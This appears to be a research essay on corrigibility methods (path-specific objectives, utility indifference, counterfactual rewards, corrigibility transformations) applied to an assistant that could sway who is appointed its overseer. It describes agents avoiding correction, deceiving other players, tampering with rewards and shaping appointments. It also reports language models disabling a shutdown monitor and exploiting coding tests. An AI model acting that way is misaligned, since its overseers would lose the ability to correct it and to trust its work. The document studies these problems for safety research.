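If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips. If the button is pressed, its utility is 10 for shutting down immediately, 5 for pressing the button and 0 for the other two options. The agent should ignore its influence on the button.

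No single action is optimal here. If the agent makes ten paperclips, people press the button, and with the button pressed it would have done better to shut down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would have done better to make paperclips. The only solution is to choose between the two at random. With equal probabilities, the agent calculates an expected utility of 5 for each. Its real utility is always 0, because it either shuts down with the button unpressed or makes paperclips with the button pressed, and both outcomes are worth 0. A default that doesn't depend on the agent's policy avoids this circularity.

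Commenters on Taylor's post identified another weakness, that the agent ignores useful evidence about the excluded variable. In one commenter's example, someone will press a button if a coin lands heads. Paperclips are valuable if the button is pressed, and staples are valuable if it is not. An agent that sees the coin should make paperclips on heads and staples on tails. Under Taylor's rule, it always makes the same product, whichever is worth more, because the button press is drawn separately and does not depend on the coin the agent saw.

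An assistant with this flaw could learn that the board had almost decided on Ben and still plan as if the choice were open. Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline avoids this if the evidence is already part of the current state, because the forecast starts from that state. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, suggests treating the action and the excluded variable as independent. Someone must still specify a probability distribution for the excluded variable, so the problem of choosing a forecast remains.

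### The barging experiment and an unplanned vacancy

In the ice-cream experiment, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1, or push a person into the river to open a short path with a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues calculate a second score that subtracts 11 for each push, to measure what the designers really want.

An ordinary agent pushes the person, earning a reward of 10 and a second score of −1, while the path-specific agent takes the long path and gets 1 on both measures. In a problem this simple, the designers could have got the same behaviour by putting the penalty into the reward, but the method is for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

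In another version, the path-specific agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person in by mistake. It then takes the short path and collects the 10. Its average reward is 1.43 and its average second score is 0.9, a difference that implies a push in about one run in twenty. Farquhar and colleagues consider taking the short path after an accident an advantage, because an agent that always took the long path would have a lower second score.

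The equivalent for oversight would be an assistant that uses a vacancy it did not seek. Suppose the head of oversight, who stops long-running agents at six in the evening, resigns for family reasons, and nobody enforces the rule until a successor arrives. An assistant with a path-specific objective would have had no reason to cause the resignation, and it would have no reason to prolong the vacancy or help end it, but it would run its agents all night while the post was empty. If the company wants the rule to hold in the meantime, someone else must have the authority to enforce it.

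The agent in the experiment caused the accident itself and still treated the result as given. Likewise, if a mistake by the assistant led the company to dismiss its head of oversight, the objective would let the assistant benefit from the dismissal. The assistant would get no credit for the dismissal when choosing the action that caused it, but it would take the new roster as given in every later decision.

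### The recommender experiment

The second experiment uses a simulated content recommender from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and small neural networks predict which articles users will click on. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and users become more interested in the topics they see. The simulation runs for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps, copies of the networks with the best scores replace the worst. This selection rewards networks whose users have become easier to predict.

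Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change tastes. They altered the score used for selection and tested all three ways to fill in the preferences. The fixed state kept preferences as they were at the start. The policy baseline simulated how preferences would change if users saw random topics. The state baseline assumed that each user came to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

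Across 100 random seeds, all three methods slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

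An assistant that is good at spotting promising projects might affect careers in much the same way. It would give more help to the teams with the strongest projects, and those teams' leaders would build the strongest records, even if its score didn't depend on appointments.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had proposed a different remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different group of users at every step so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it causes. It worked in their simplest tests but not in the recommender. In Farquhar and colleagues' replication, it slowed the drift at first, but it also made the networks more accurate, which eventually led to more drift. A company that rotated its assistants between departments could run into the same problem. If the assistants were copies of one model with the same objective, rotation might not even weaken the incentive, since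 a promotion that one copy influenced would still benefit another.

### Why experiments usually cannot supply the score

A company often can't estimate path-specific scores by trying out different kinds of help and recording what happens. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) proves that even perfect data from every possible experiment is often not enough.

Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia, for which doctors give antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Suppose we want to know how the drug would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without the drug. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so we would need to know what pneumonia the same patient would have with the drug and without it, and no experiment can show both. We can answer the same question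 about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

In general, an experiment cannot identify a path-specific effect if some variable W meets three conditions:

- the cause affects W along a permitted path;
- W affects the outcome along a permitted path;
- W also affects the outcome along a cut path.

Avin and colleagues call W a recanting witness because it must take one value for one path and a different value for another in the same calculation. If no such variable exists and the outside factors are independent, experiments can identify the effect. Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem, but their wording appears to include a stray "no" that reverses the condition. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) restates the theorem correctly.

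For overseer selection, the recanting witness is project success, which affects later value both directly and through the appointment. Suppose Ana's main project succeeds in 50% of cases if the assistant does nothing and in 80% if it helps. For simplicity, also suppose the committee appoints Ana exactly when her project succeeds. Later value is 20 if the project succeeds and Ana is there to extend it, and 10 otherwise.

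To score helping, we need to know how often the project would succeed with help and Ana would also have got the post without help. This depends on how many projects would succeed both with and without help, which the two success rates don't determine.

| How help affects individual projects | Projects that succeed both with and without help | Later value in the score for helping |
|---|---|---|
| Help rescues some projects and never harms any | 50% | 15 |
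| Success with help is independent of success without it | 40% | 14 |
| Help rescues every failing project but spoils some good ones | 30% | 13 |

Any trial would show the same 50% and 80% in all three cases, because each project either gets the help or doesn't. Doing nothing gives a later value of 15, so experiments cannot even show whether helping lowers later value along the permitted path or leaves it unchanged. Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a similar pair of models that give the same results in every experiment, although an outcome is certain in one and has a probability of 5/6 in the other.

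The earlier scores of 25 and 23 did not have this problem. In that version, project results affected only present value and the appointment affected only later value, so we could estimate each average separately and add them. The problem arises when the value of good results depends on who holds the post, for example if only Ana would extend a successful project. Avin and colleagues likewise note that linear models are an exception to their theorem.

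Later research has extended this result without removing the obstacle. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) covers cases with hidden common causes, where a group of variables can act as the recanting witness. A director who quietly supports a favourite's projects and also sits on the appointments committee would be such a hidden cause. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (July 2026) still described these effects as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions about how the data arise.

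### What simulation and extra assumptions provide

In a simulation, the designers write the functions and can run the same case twice with the same random draws, once with the action and once with the default. This gives them both values of project success, so they can calculate the score exactly. But the score is exact only for the simulator. If the designers assumed that help never spoils a good project, the simulation will give 15 in the example above even if the real figure is 13.

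Another option is to assume that success with help and success without it are independent, which gives 14. Designers implicitly make this assumption when they sample the default roster separately from everything else, as in Farquhar and colleagues' formula for the policy baseline. It is stronger than the usual assumption that different variables have independent outside factors. According to *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), the usual assumption is not enough when there is a recanting witness. Independence is also doubtful for real projects, because a project good enough to succeed alone will probably succeed with help too. The true figure is therefore likely to be above 14.

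Sometimes a range for the later value is enough to choose an action. We can work out from the two success rates alone that the later value of helping is between 13 and 15, compared with 15 for doing nothing. If helping adds more than 2 points of present value, it is the better choice even if its later value is only 13.

Holding the intermediate variable at a fixed state avoids the need for counterfactuals. Pearl points out that experiments can estimate a controlled effect if they randomise both the cause and the intermediate variable. For the roster, however, the company would have to assign heads of oversight at random, which few boards would accept outside a simulation.

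Researchers can also learn more from experiments when the assistant influences an appointment without going through project results, for instance by summarising the candidates' files. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) gives three assumptions under which researchers can estimate the effect along such a route. Every kind of case must have some chance of receiving each action, certain pairs of variables must have no unmeasured common causes, and certain variables must be independent across counterfactual worlds. The company could then estimate how much the summaries affect later value through the appointment, but not the full path-specific score.

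A poor estimate does not bring the incentive back. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all their approximations remove the path from the agent's action to the delicate state, so none of them gives the agent a reason to influence that state. If the company misjudges Ana's chance of getting the post, the assistant may prepare for the wrong head or misjudge which projects will be useful later, but it still cannot raise its score by getting her the post. The company therefore needs to be much more careful about keeping the forecast independent of the assistant's work than about making it accurate.

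### Later uses of the method

Few applications have been published. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) used a path-specific objective to stop an agent from deceiving another player in two small games.

In one game, the agent is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and the other player wants to attack only if the agent is weak. The agent gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for acting as its type prefers (defending if strong, retreating if weak). An ordinary agent always defends, so the other player takes it to be strong. Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the agent's action to the other player's decision, and the agent learned to retreat when weak. Under their payoffs, this honest policy earns 2.8 points on average, only slightly less than the deceptive policy's 2.9.

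In the other game, the agent can earn points only by influencing the other player, who has to guess a number that the agent can see. Honest reports would help them both, but in some rounds the agent can earn more by misleading the player. With the arrow removed, nothing the agent does affects its score, so it learns nothing. The same would happen to an assistant helping a committee shortlist candidates for an oversight post. Its work has value only through the appointment, so an objective that cuts that path gives it no reason to do the job well.

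Sahbane and colleagues' own alternative, called shielding, handled both games. It tests each new policy for deception and keeps the previous safe policy if the new one fails. The agent can still influence the other player honestly. However, the method needs a safe initial policy, and its test checks every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games. To use it for appointments, the company would also need a definition of improper influence that a program could check.

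Work since 2024 has mostly stayed close to the underlying theory. Ward and colleagues mention path-specific objectives as one use for graphical tests of incentives. The short-horizon training in *MONA* doesn't require anyone to forecast the roster of overseers. However, the agent also stops planning for later benefits unrelated to appointments, unless the people who approve its actions take those benefits into account.

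## Keeping the agent's goal independent of who oversees it

A new overseer can change both what an agent may do and the goal it works towards. An agent that plans for its current goal then has a reason to keep out any overseer who would change that goal. Several methods remove this reason by changing how the goal is defined. Some compensate the agent for whatever it would lose under a different overseer, and others take the goal from a source that the agent's actions cannot affect. They resemble a path-specific objective, which is more general, but they differ in whom the agent serves after the overseer changes.

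### Compensating the agent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to destroy it with a detonator. The system has a reason to seize the detonator or control the person. Armstrong proposes making the system indifferent to the explosion while leaving the rest of its utility function unchanged.

Take an event X with two outcomes, 0 and 1, and group together all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, the designers shift the utility u of every world where X = 1 to

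u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

where U(E₁) is the average utility of the group's worlds in which X = 1, and U(E₀) is the average where X = 0. The two averages are now equal. Armstrong proves that the probability of X then makes no difference to what the agent does before X happens.

Armstrong recommends an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. An appointment is different because the assistant's work shifts the odds. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use a version that allows for this. In their model the agent acts, people press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they press it, the agent switches from its normal utility, U_N, to a utility for shutting down, U_S, plus a top-up that depends on its first action, a:

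f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without the shutdown, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when people press the button and will not give up any utility to change the chance that they press it.

In the roster example, Ben's appointment takes the place of the button press. The agent's later value is 20 if Ana oversees it and 10 if Ben does, so a top-up of 10 makes up the difference if Ben gets the post.

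| Assistant's action | No top-up | Top-up of 10 if Ben gets the post | Same top-up, but Ana is now worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Help all teams evenly | 25.5 | 30 | 35.5 |
| Favour Ana's team | 26 | 28 | 36 |

With the correct top-up, the later value is 20 whoever gets the post. The actions then differ only in present task value, so the assistant helps evenly. If Ben takes over, the assistant follows his instructions, because the top-up is the same whatever the assistant does next and so cannot affect its later choices.

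### When the forecasts are wrong

The last column of the table shows what happens if the forecasts go out of date. Suppose the company wins a contract that makes Ana's wider permissions worth 30, and nobody recalculates the top-up. Ana is again worth 10 points more than Ben, so the assistant favours her team. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. If Ana's plans lost value instead, the old top-up would be too large and the assistant would have a reason to help Ben.

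A small error might not change what this assistant does, because the assistant favours Ana's team only when Ana is worth over 8 points more than Ben. But another assistant that would lose fewer points by influencing the committee might act on the same error. A path-specific objective does not have this weakness.

The top-up also has to match the agent's forecasts. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) say that designers should calculate it using the agent's model of the world when that model is inaccurate. A company with excellent forecasts could still get the top-up wrong if the assistant expected more from Ana than the company did.

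Correct averages are not always enough either. Soares and colleagues prove that, before the button press, their agent behaves exactly like one that believes nobody will press the button. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, its calculation gives 10, because it assumes the button will stay unpressed, and that now happens only on heads. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

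An assistant could treat an appointment the same way. Suppose the company has an even chance of winning a contract, and the expected later value if Ana is appointed is 30 with the contract and 10 without it. The average is still 20. If the assistant could arrange for Ben to get the post whenever the company lost the contract, Ana would serve only when the company won. The expected later value given her appointment would rise to 30, and when Ben served, the top-up would bring the assistant's total to the same 30. Manipulating the appointment would therefore raise the assistant's score by 10 points.

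If the top-up were recalculated after the contract decision but before the committee meets, this gain would disappear, because losing the contract would then lower the score under either head. Soares and colleagues note that in more complex settings the agent needs a separate correction for every partial history.

### What an indifferent assistant has no reason to do

Suppose the assistant could write a handover file that would help it work under Ben. Writing it takes 0.1 points away from present work and raises the later value under Ben from 10 to 15. An ordinary maximiser that helps evenly would gain 2.15 points on average. With indifference, the top-up falls from 10 to 5, so the later value including the top-up stays at 20. The score would drop from 30 to 29.9, so the assistant doesn't write the file.

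The assistant would also accept harm to Ben's position for a trivial gain. If a shortcut saved 0.1 points of work but made the assistant useless under Ben's stricter rules, the top-up would grow to cover the loss and the score would be 30.1. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would spend no effort making the machinery respond to a shutdown command, even if its shutdown utility heavily penalised machinery that kept running. They consider this problem harder to fix than the coin-toss one, because compensation for losses under shutdown is central to the method.

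A path-specific objective would handle the handover file better. If its forecast gives Ben a 0.50 chance, the file adds 2.5 points of later value and subtracts 0.1. But neither method gives the assistant a reason to protect the appointment itself. If someone forged the committee's vote, reporting the forgery would take effort, and any resulting change of head would add nothing to the score.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) offers a partial counterexample. It adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent so that the agent does not resist when "authorized parties" change its goals. The resulting agent has an incentive to protect key elements of that layer. This incentive could lead an assistant to keep the channel for new instructions working, but would not obviously lead it to protect the process by which a company decides who the authorised parties are.

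A company could instead make these duties part of the assistant's present work. One point for a good handover file, awarded regardless of who gets the post, would raise the score for writing it to 30.9. Rewarding reports of irregularities is riskier, because an assistant could earn the reward with false alarms. The reward should also not depend on who holds the post afterwards, or the assistant would again have a stake in the result.

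### Learning a goal without steering it

So far the new head has mattered mainly through permissions. Suppose instead that the new head sets the assistant's goal, so the assistant learns from the appointment what it should pursue. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. They define two properties that such learning should have:

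- **Unriggable** learning means that the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities.
- **Uninfluenceable** learning is stricter. The reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change.

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals an existing fact, so the learning is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the learning is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career. If the mother will certainly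 say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick a career by picking a parent, so the learning is riggable.

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent is rewarded for a white win if it plays white and for a black win if it plays black. Before the toss, it can swap these two rewards. After the swap, each reward still has a probability of one half, but the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

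If the new head sets the assistant's goal, the choice between Ana and Ben is riggable, because the assistant can raise Ana's chance from 0.50 to 0.80. Equal odds would not be enough to make it safe, because the assistant could still change which candidate is chosen in which circumstances. Suppose the committee plans to choose Ana if the market grows next quarter and Ben if it shrinks, and the two outcomes are equally likely. An assistant that drafts the selection criteria could reverse them in advance. Each candidate would still have a 0.50 chance, but the company would get Ben, the cautious head, in a growing market and Ana, the expansive one, in a shrinking market.

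Riggable learning can also make an agent avoid finding out what its goal should be. Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small gridworld where both parents would say "doctor". Until the agent asked, its learning process gave each career equal weight. The agent therefore never asked and went straight to the banker's money, which scored 4.9 by its own calculation and −0.1 by the correct reward function. An assistant that averaged Ana's and Ben's goals while the post was vacant could have a similar reason to delay the appointment, even if it knew the committee would choose Ben.

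### The overseer who would have got the post

Armstrong and colleagues show that counterfactuals can make any such learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate this with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward function that someone wrote there an hour ago, it cannot influence its goal. If it must maximise whatever is written there in an hour, it can write the reward function itself. It again cannot influence its goal if it must maximise what would have been written there in an hour had nobody switched it on. It can still write on the paper, but this reveals nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

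*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea into counterfactual reward functions. The agent predicts which reward function its users would have given it if it had followed a fixed safe policy, and pursues that reward function in the real world. Under certain assumptions, its only possible reason to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one. This is usually harmless, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might interrogate its users to learn faster.

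In the roster example, this agent would pursue the goal of the overseer who would have got the post without its influence, so it would gain nothing by getting Ana appointed. The difficulty is that after a legitimate succession, the agent should obey the new overseer.

Suppose the safe policy is to do nothing, and the assistant helps evenly. If one random draw represents the committee's leaning, then in 5 cases out of 100 Ana gets a post that would otherwise have gone to Ben. In those cases, the assistant's goal is the one Ben would have set, even though Ana and the committee have followed every rule. The assistant cannot tell which cases these are, so whenever Ana wins, it weights her goal at 10/11 and Ben's at 1/11. If she tells it to stop and Ben would not have, carrying on still serves part of its goal.

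The problem would grow with each succession. If each of ten appointments had an independent 5% chance of going differently, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. Eventually the counterfactual head might be someone who has left the company, and the assistant would have to guess what that person would want as head, despite never having held the post.

Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real change to its reward function if nobody would have made that change under the safe policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that this kind of counterfactual is not useful when people want actual control over the agent. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, which an organisation that appoints new overseers needs to be able to do.

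### Planning with one roster and obeying another

Perhaps the agent needs the counterfactual only for planning. It could plan as if its actions had no effect on who becomes its overseer, and still obey whoever actually does. Everitt and colleagues' current-reward optimisation comes close to this. At each step, the agent judges possible futures by the reward function it has now. If its users change the function, it follows the new one from the next step.

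Whether a current-reward agent avoids correction depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues use a gridworld where an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change its own reward settings. An ordinary agent sets them to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A current-reward agent that takes future changes of goal into account avoids the user, because correction would stop it collecting rocks. One that plans as if it will always keep its present goal doesn't avoid the user or change the settings.

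Suppose Ana would leave the assistant's goal alone and Ben would rewrite it. If the assistant plans for the rewrite, it has a reason to keep Ben from overseeing it. If it ignores the rewrite, the change of goal gives it no reason to prefer either candidate, and it pursues the new goal once Ben has rewritten it. The training method may affect which kind of assistant a company gets. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that, of two standard learning algorithms, some variants of SARSA account for such changes and Q-learning ignores them.

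The reply works for changes of goal but not for changes of permissions. The guarantee assumes that the reward function is private, meaning changing it has no direct effect on the rest of the world, but a change of head does have such effects. Ana would let the assistant take on more kinds of work whatever its goal, so the assistant would still favour her team. The designers would need to add a top-up or a path-specific objective to deal with this.

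An assistant with a path-specific objective would help evenly and then follow the actual appointee. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a more general technique, editing the model that an agent plans with, and a path-specific objective is one case of it. Deleting everything of value from the planning model would always produce indifference, but it would also disconnect the agent's behaviour from its reward, so the hard part is choosing edits that keep the agent useful.

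Planning with a false model has a drawback even when the edits are sensible. Everitt and colleagues warn that a current-reward agent may leave itself unable to achieve a new goal. For example, an assistant that plans as if its present goal will last could delete records that only Ben's goal would need.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe another way to keep actual control, called a causal counterfactual. The agent's reward depends on events that the agent can neither influence nor distinguish from the real choice. In their example, a robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later sell drinks to people who wear them. If it is rewarded for every drink it sells to someone with a wristband, it gives everyone a wristband. If the reward for a drink instead depends on rare, random identity checks by a human, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are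 adults.

The designers can extend this to Ana and Ben using the committee's random draw. A draw below 0.50 gives Ana the post under all three actions, and a draw of 0.80 or above gives it to Ben under all three. If the designers counted later value only in these cases, it would be 0.50 × 20 + 0.20 × 10 = 12 for every action. The total scores would be 12, 22 and 20, so the assistant would help evenly. After the appointment, it can earn later value only if the actual head would have won anyway, so it has a reason to follow that head. But if it discovered that its help had decided the appointment, it could earn no later value and would have no reason to follow anyone. The designers must also make an assumption about the committee that they cannot confirm from the odds alone.

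None of these methods lets the agent determine whether an appointment is legitimate. An assistant that obeys the actual holder of the post would also obey someone who got it through a forged vote. A counterfactual assistant might ignore the forger if the forgery depended on its own work, but it would also ignore a properly appointed head whose appointment depended on its work. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn its goal in an uninfluenceable way and plan as if nobody would change its learning process. If the counterfactual caused trouble, its users could then switch the agent to following its current reward function. Someone must still decide who has the authority to make that switch.

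### Two recent constructions

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, converts almost any goal into one that accepts updates sent through designated channels. The agent is first given a way to refuse updates without effort, so it has no reason to work to prevent them. Each action is then scored by the value it would have under the old goal if the agent refused updates. The agent gets this score whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It also chooses each action for the immediate score alone, so it has no reason to protect future scores. Hudson proves that the new goal leads to the same actions as the old one, apart from accepting updates, and that the agent performs just as well before an update arrives.

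In one experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it found a plan to do this in their reasoning. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. When instructed to pursue the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1% of cases but still exploited the tests about 92% of the time.

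Hudson models a single "principal", the developer who sets the goal, and does not discuss a change of personnel. A new head could use the same channel, and the agent would accept the new head's updates. If Ben's limits on the assistant's work arrived as an update that it could refuse, the later value in the score would be 20 under either candidate. The scores would be 20, 30 and 28 plus the bonus, as with the top-up. The assistant would also have no reason to prepare for Ben's update, because its score is calculated as if it refuses it. If Ben's limits were instead blocked access or a smaller budget, refusing updates would not avoid them, and the assistant would again score more by favouring Ana's team.

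The guarantee does not determine who should control the channel. Hudson warns that the method would also let someone redirect an AI system from broad social benefit to private interests. People must therefore choose carefully which channels to designate, who may send updates through them and which updates those people may make. Hudson suggests doing this through voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies.

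Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five values instead of relying on compensation. In order, they are deference to the human, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and ordinary task reward. The weights are far enough apart that task reward, which has an upper limit, cannot outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the agent always waits for the human's decision rather than acting alone or shutting itself down.

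In that one-round game, a single fixed policy represents the human, and nobody can replace the human before the round ends. The proof that the agent defers doesn't depend on how good the human's judgement is, so it would apply to either Ana or Ben. But a separate guarantee, that the human benefits on average, assumes an overseer who always switches the agent off when continuing looks worse than stopping. If the assistant's earlier work had helped a less vigilant candidate get the post, the assistant would still defer, but this guarantee would no longer hold.

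The value that protects the off switch would not reflect such a change. It measures whether the switch would work if the overseer used it, which doesn't depend on whether the overseer ever intends to use it. The low-impact value could reflect the change only if the designers included a measure of who holds the post.

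## Checking whether overseer selection meets the method's conditions

Both a path-specific objective and a correctly calculated top-up remove an agent's reason to influence the roster, but an agent can still do harm without a reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want a state that designers protect in this way to be stable as well as delicate.

A delicate state is both subtle, meaning hard to reward, and manipulable, meaning easy to harm on purpose. If designers could write a good reward for the roster, they could use that instead of the method, and if nobody could manipulate the roster, there would be nothing to prevent. Whether the method is enough depends on stability, which means that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to do harm. Applying these conditions to appointments is again an extension. In most organisations the roster is probably delicate, but it is much less clear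 whether it is stable, especially when two candidates are closely matched.

### Why a roster is hard to reward

Farquhar and colleagues describe five cases in which a state is hard to reward. In the simplest, there is no accepted ranking of the possible states. Ana would use the assistant more widely and Ben would be more careful, and which is better depends on the company's situation and on what people think AI systems should do. Even where a ranking exists, it may be unethical to build it into a system. Their concern is with users' political views, but a company would also struggle to defend having its engineers write down scores for the candidates for head of oversight.

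A second case is vagueness, where the candidates can be ranked but nobody trusts the designers to describe the ranking. Committees interview people partly because they can't write a formula for what makes a good overseer. The designers may also work for one of the candidates.

The third case, an unenforceable reward, fits overseers particularly well. If an agent modifies the program that issues its reward, the modified program may no longer penalise the modification. Similarly, an agent that influences who oversees it may get an overseer who won't penalise that influence. In the original example, an ordinary maximiser scores 26 for favouring Ana's team and 25.5 for helping evenly. A 2-point penalty for favouring a candidate would stop it if every head applied the penalty. But if only Ben would apply it, favouring Ana's team also makes the penalty less likely, because it lowers Ben's chance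 of getting the post to 0.20. The expected penalty is then 0.20 × 2 = 0.4, and favouring Ana's team still scores 25.6.

The law can also forbid a reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an asset's price, because deliberately moving it may be market manipulation. This case would often not apply to a post inside a private company, but it could apply to a public regulator if the law restricts attempts to influence who runs it.

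Finally, designers may leave something out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law without considering the political consequences. This seems the strongest reason for a roster, because it holds even if someone finds a perfect ranking of candidates. The company wants the committee to choose the head and the head to judge the assistant, but an assistant rewarded for good appointments would be helping to choose its own judge.

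The assistant's objective never mentioned Ana or Ben, but leaving the roster out of the reward is not enough. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about delicate states in general.

### Whether deliberate influence is easy

The roster in the example is easy to manipulate. The assistant can raise Ana's chance of being selected to 0.80 by giving up 2 points of present work, without lying or breaking any rule.

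Some ways of choosing overseers are harder to manipulate. If a company drew its overseers at random from a large pool, better project results would not help anyone get the post. An outside body that chose them without seeing the results would also be harder to influence, at least in this way. Few companies would do either, because they want overseers who have done good work.

### The case for and against stability

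Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if people fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that already withstand competitive pressures, such as people's political preferences.

Appointments face such pressures too. Candidates promote themselves, colleagues lobby for their friends, and rival departments want their own person in charge. Committee members learn to discount some of this. Formal rules add protection by requiring published criteria and several interviewers, and by barring people from judging a relative or close colleague. An assistant's ordinary help is one of many influences, and the others may cancel it out.

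However, competition can also produce close contests, where a small influence may decide the result. Suppose the committee gives each candidate a score, and the assistant's ordinary work adds 2 points to Ana's. The gap between the scores also varies for reasons nobody controls, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points for an erratic committee and 2 points for a consistent one.

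| Contest before the assistant's help | Ana's chance with an erratic committee | Ana's chance with a consistent committee |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben are level | rises from 0.50 to 0.58 | rises from 0.50 to 0.84 |
| Ben leads by 10 points | rises from 0.16 to 0.21 | stays close to 0 |

The help makes little difference when Ben is well ahead, but when the candidates are level, it affects the consistent committee's decision much more than the erratic one's. So a company that improves its procedure by relying on evidence instead of impressions may make close contests more sensitive to the assistant's work. Close contests may be common, since shortlisting removes the weaker candidates.

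Farquhar and colleagues call a system safe if it withstands ordinary use and secure if it withstands an attacker. In computing, making users type out a full command before deleting their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while requiring a secret password helps with both. Their method suits systems that are safe but not secure. A formal rule requiring two signatures protects an appointments committee against clerical accidents, but not against a record that looks better because of the assistant's help, since both signatories would be reading the same record.

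Stability is about harm, and a change in someone's chance of getting a post is not always harmful. If Ana and Ben would be equally good, it may not matter much that the assistant's work decided between them, since luck decides many appointments anyway. Consistently favouring one kind of candidate is more worrying. If ordinary help raised the more permissive candidate's chance by 0.05 in each of 100 contests, the expected number of posts going to the more permissive candidate would rise by five. If the help favoured the more cautious candidate as often and by as much, the expected number would not change.

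A single example can show that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues consider proving stability an open problem. They describe stability as contingent, empirical and "a matter of degree", because some ordinary behaviour could always harm a state that is easy to manipulate. A company therefore can't permanently certify its appointments procedure as stable. It can check more narrowly whether the work this assistant is likely to do for these teams could decide this contest.

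### When the most useful work favours one candidate

Suppose favouring Ana's team is worth 11 points of present value instead of 8. Everything else in the example stays the same, including the 0.80 chance that Ana gets the post if the assistant favours her team.

| Assistant's action | Ordinary score | Path-specific score | Score with a top-up of 10 under Ben | Ana's actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
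| Do nothing | 15 | 15 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Help all teams evenly | 25.5 | 25 | 30 | 0.55 |
| Favour Ana's team | 29 | 26 | 31 | 0.80 |

The path-specific assistant favours Ana's team, by a score of 26 to 25. It has no incentive to influence the appointment, because its score uses the same later value of 15 whatever it does. The indifferent assistant also favours her team, by 31 to 30. Ana's chance of being appointed still rises by 0.30, even though both methods work as intended.

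The extra value could easily come from Ana's permissiveness. If her team already lets the assistant do more kinds of work, the assistant will complete more tasks in an hour there. Her permissiveness would make her valuable to the objective later, and it also makes her team the best one to help now. In a company with many managers, even an assistant with no incentive to influence appointments would tend to strengthen the records of the managers who restrict it least.

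This is an incentivised side effect, a systematic effect on the roster that arises because the actions that score best also happen to change it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a recommender where the posts that most interest users, given their current views, are also the ones that would radicalise them. The recommender can radicalise users without benefiting from it. They leave the study of such effects to future work, though preferences kept drifting in their own recommender experiment, which is a mild case.

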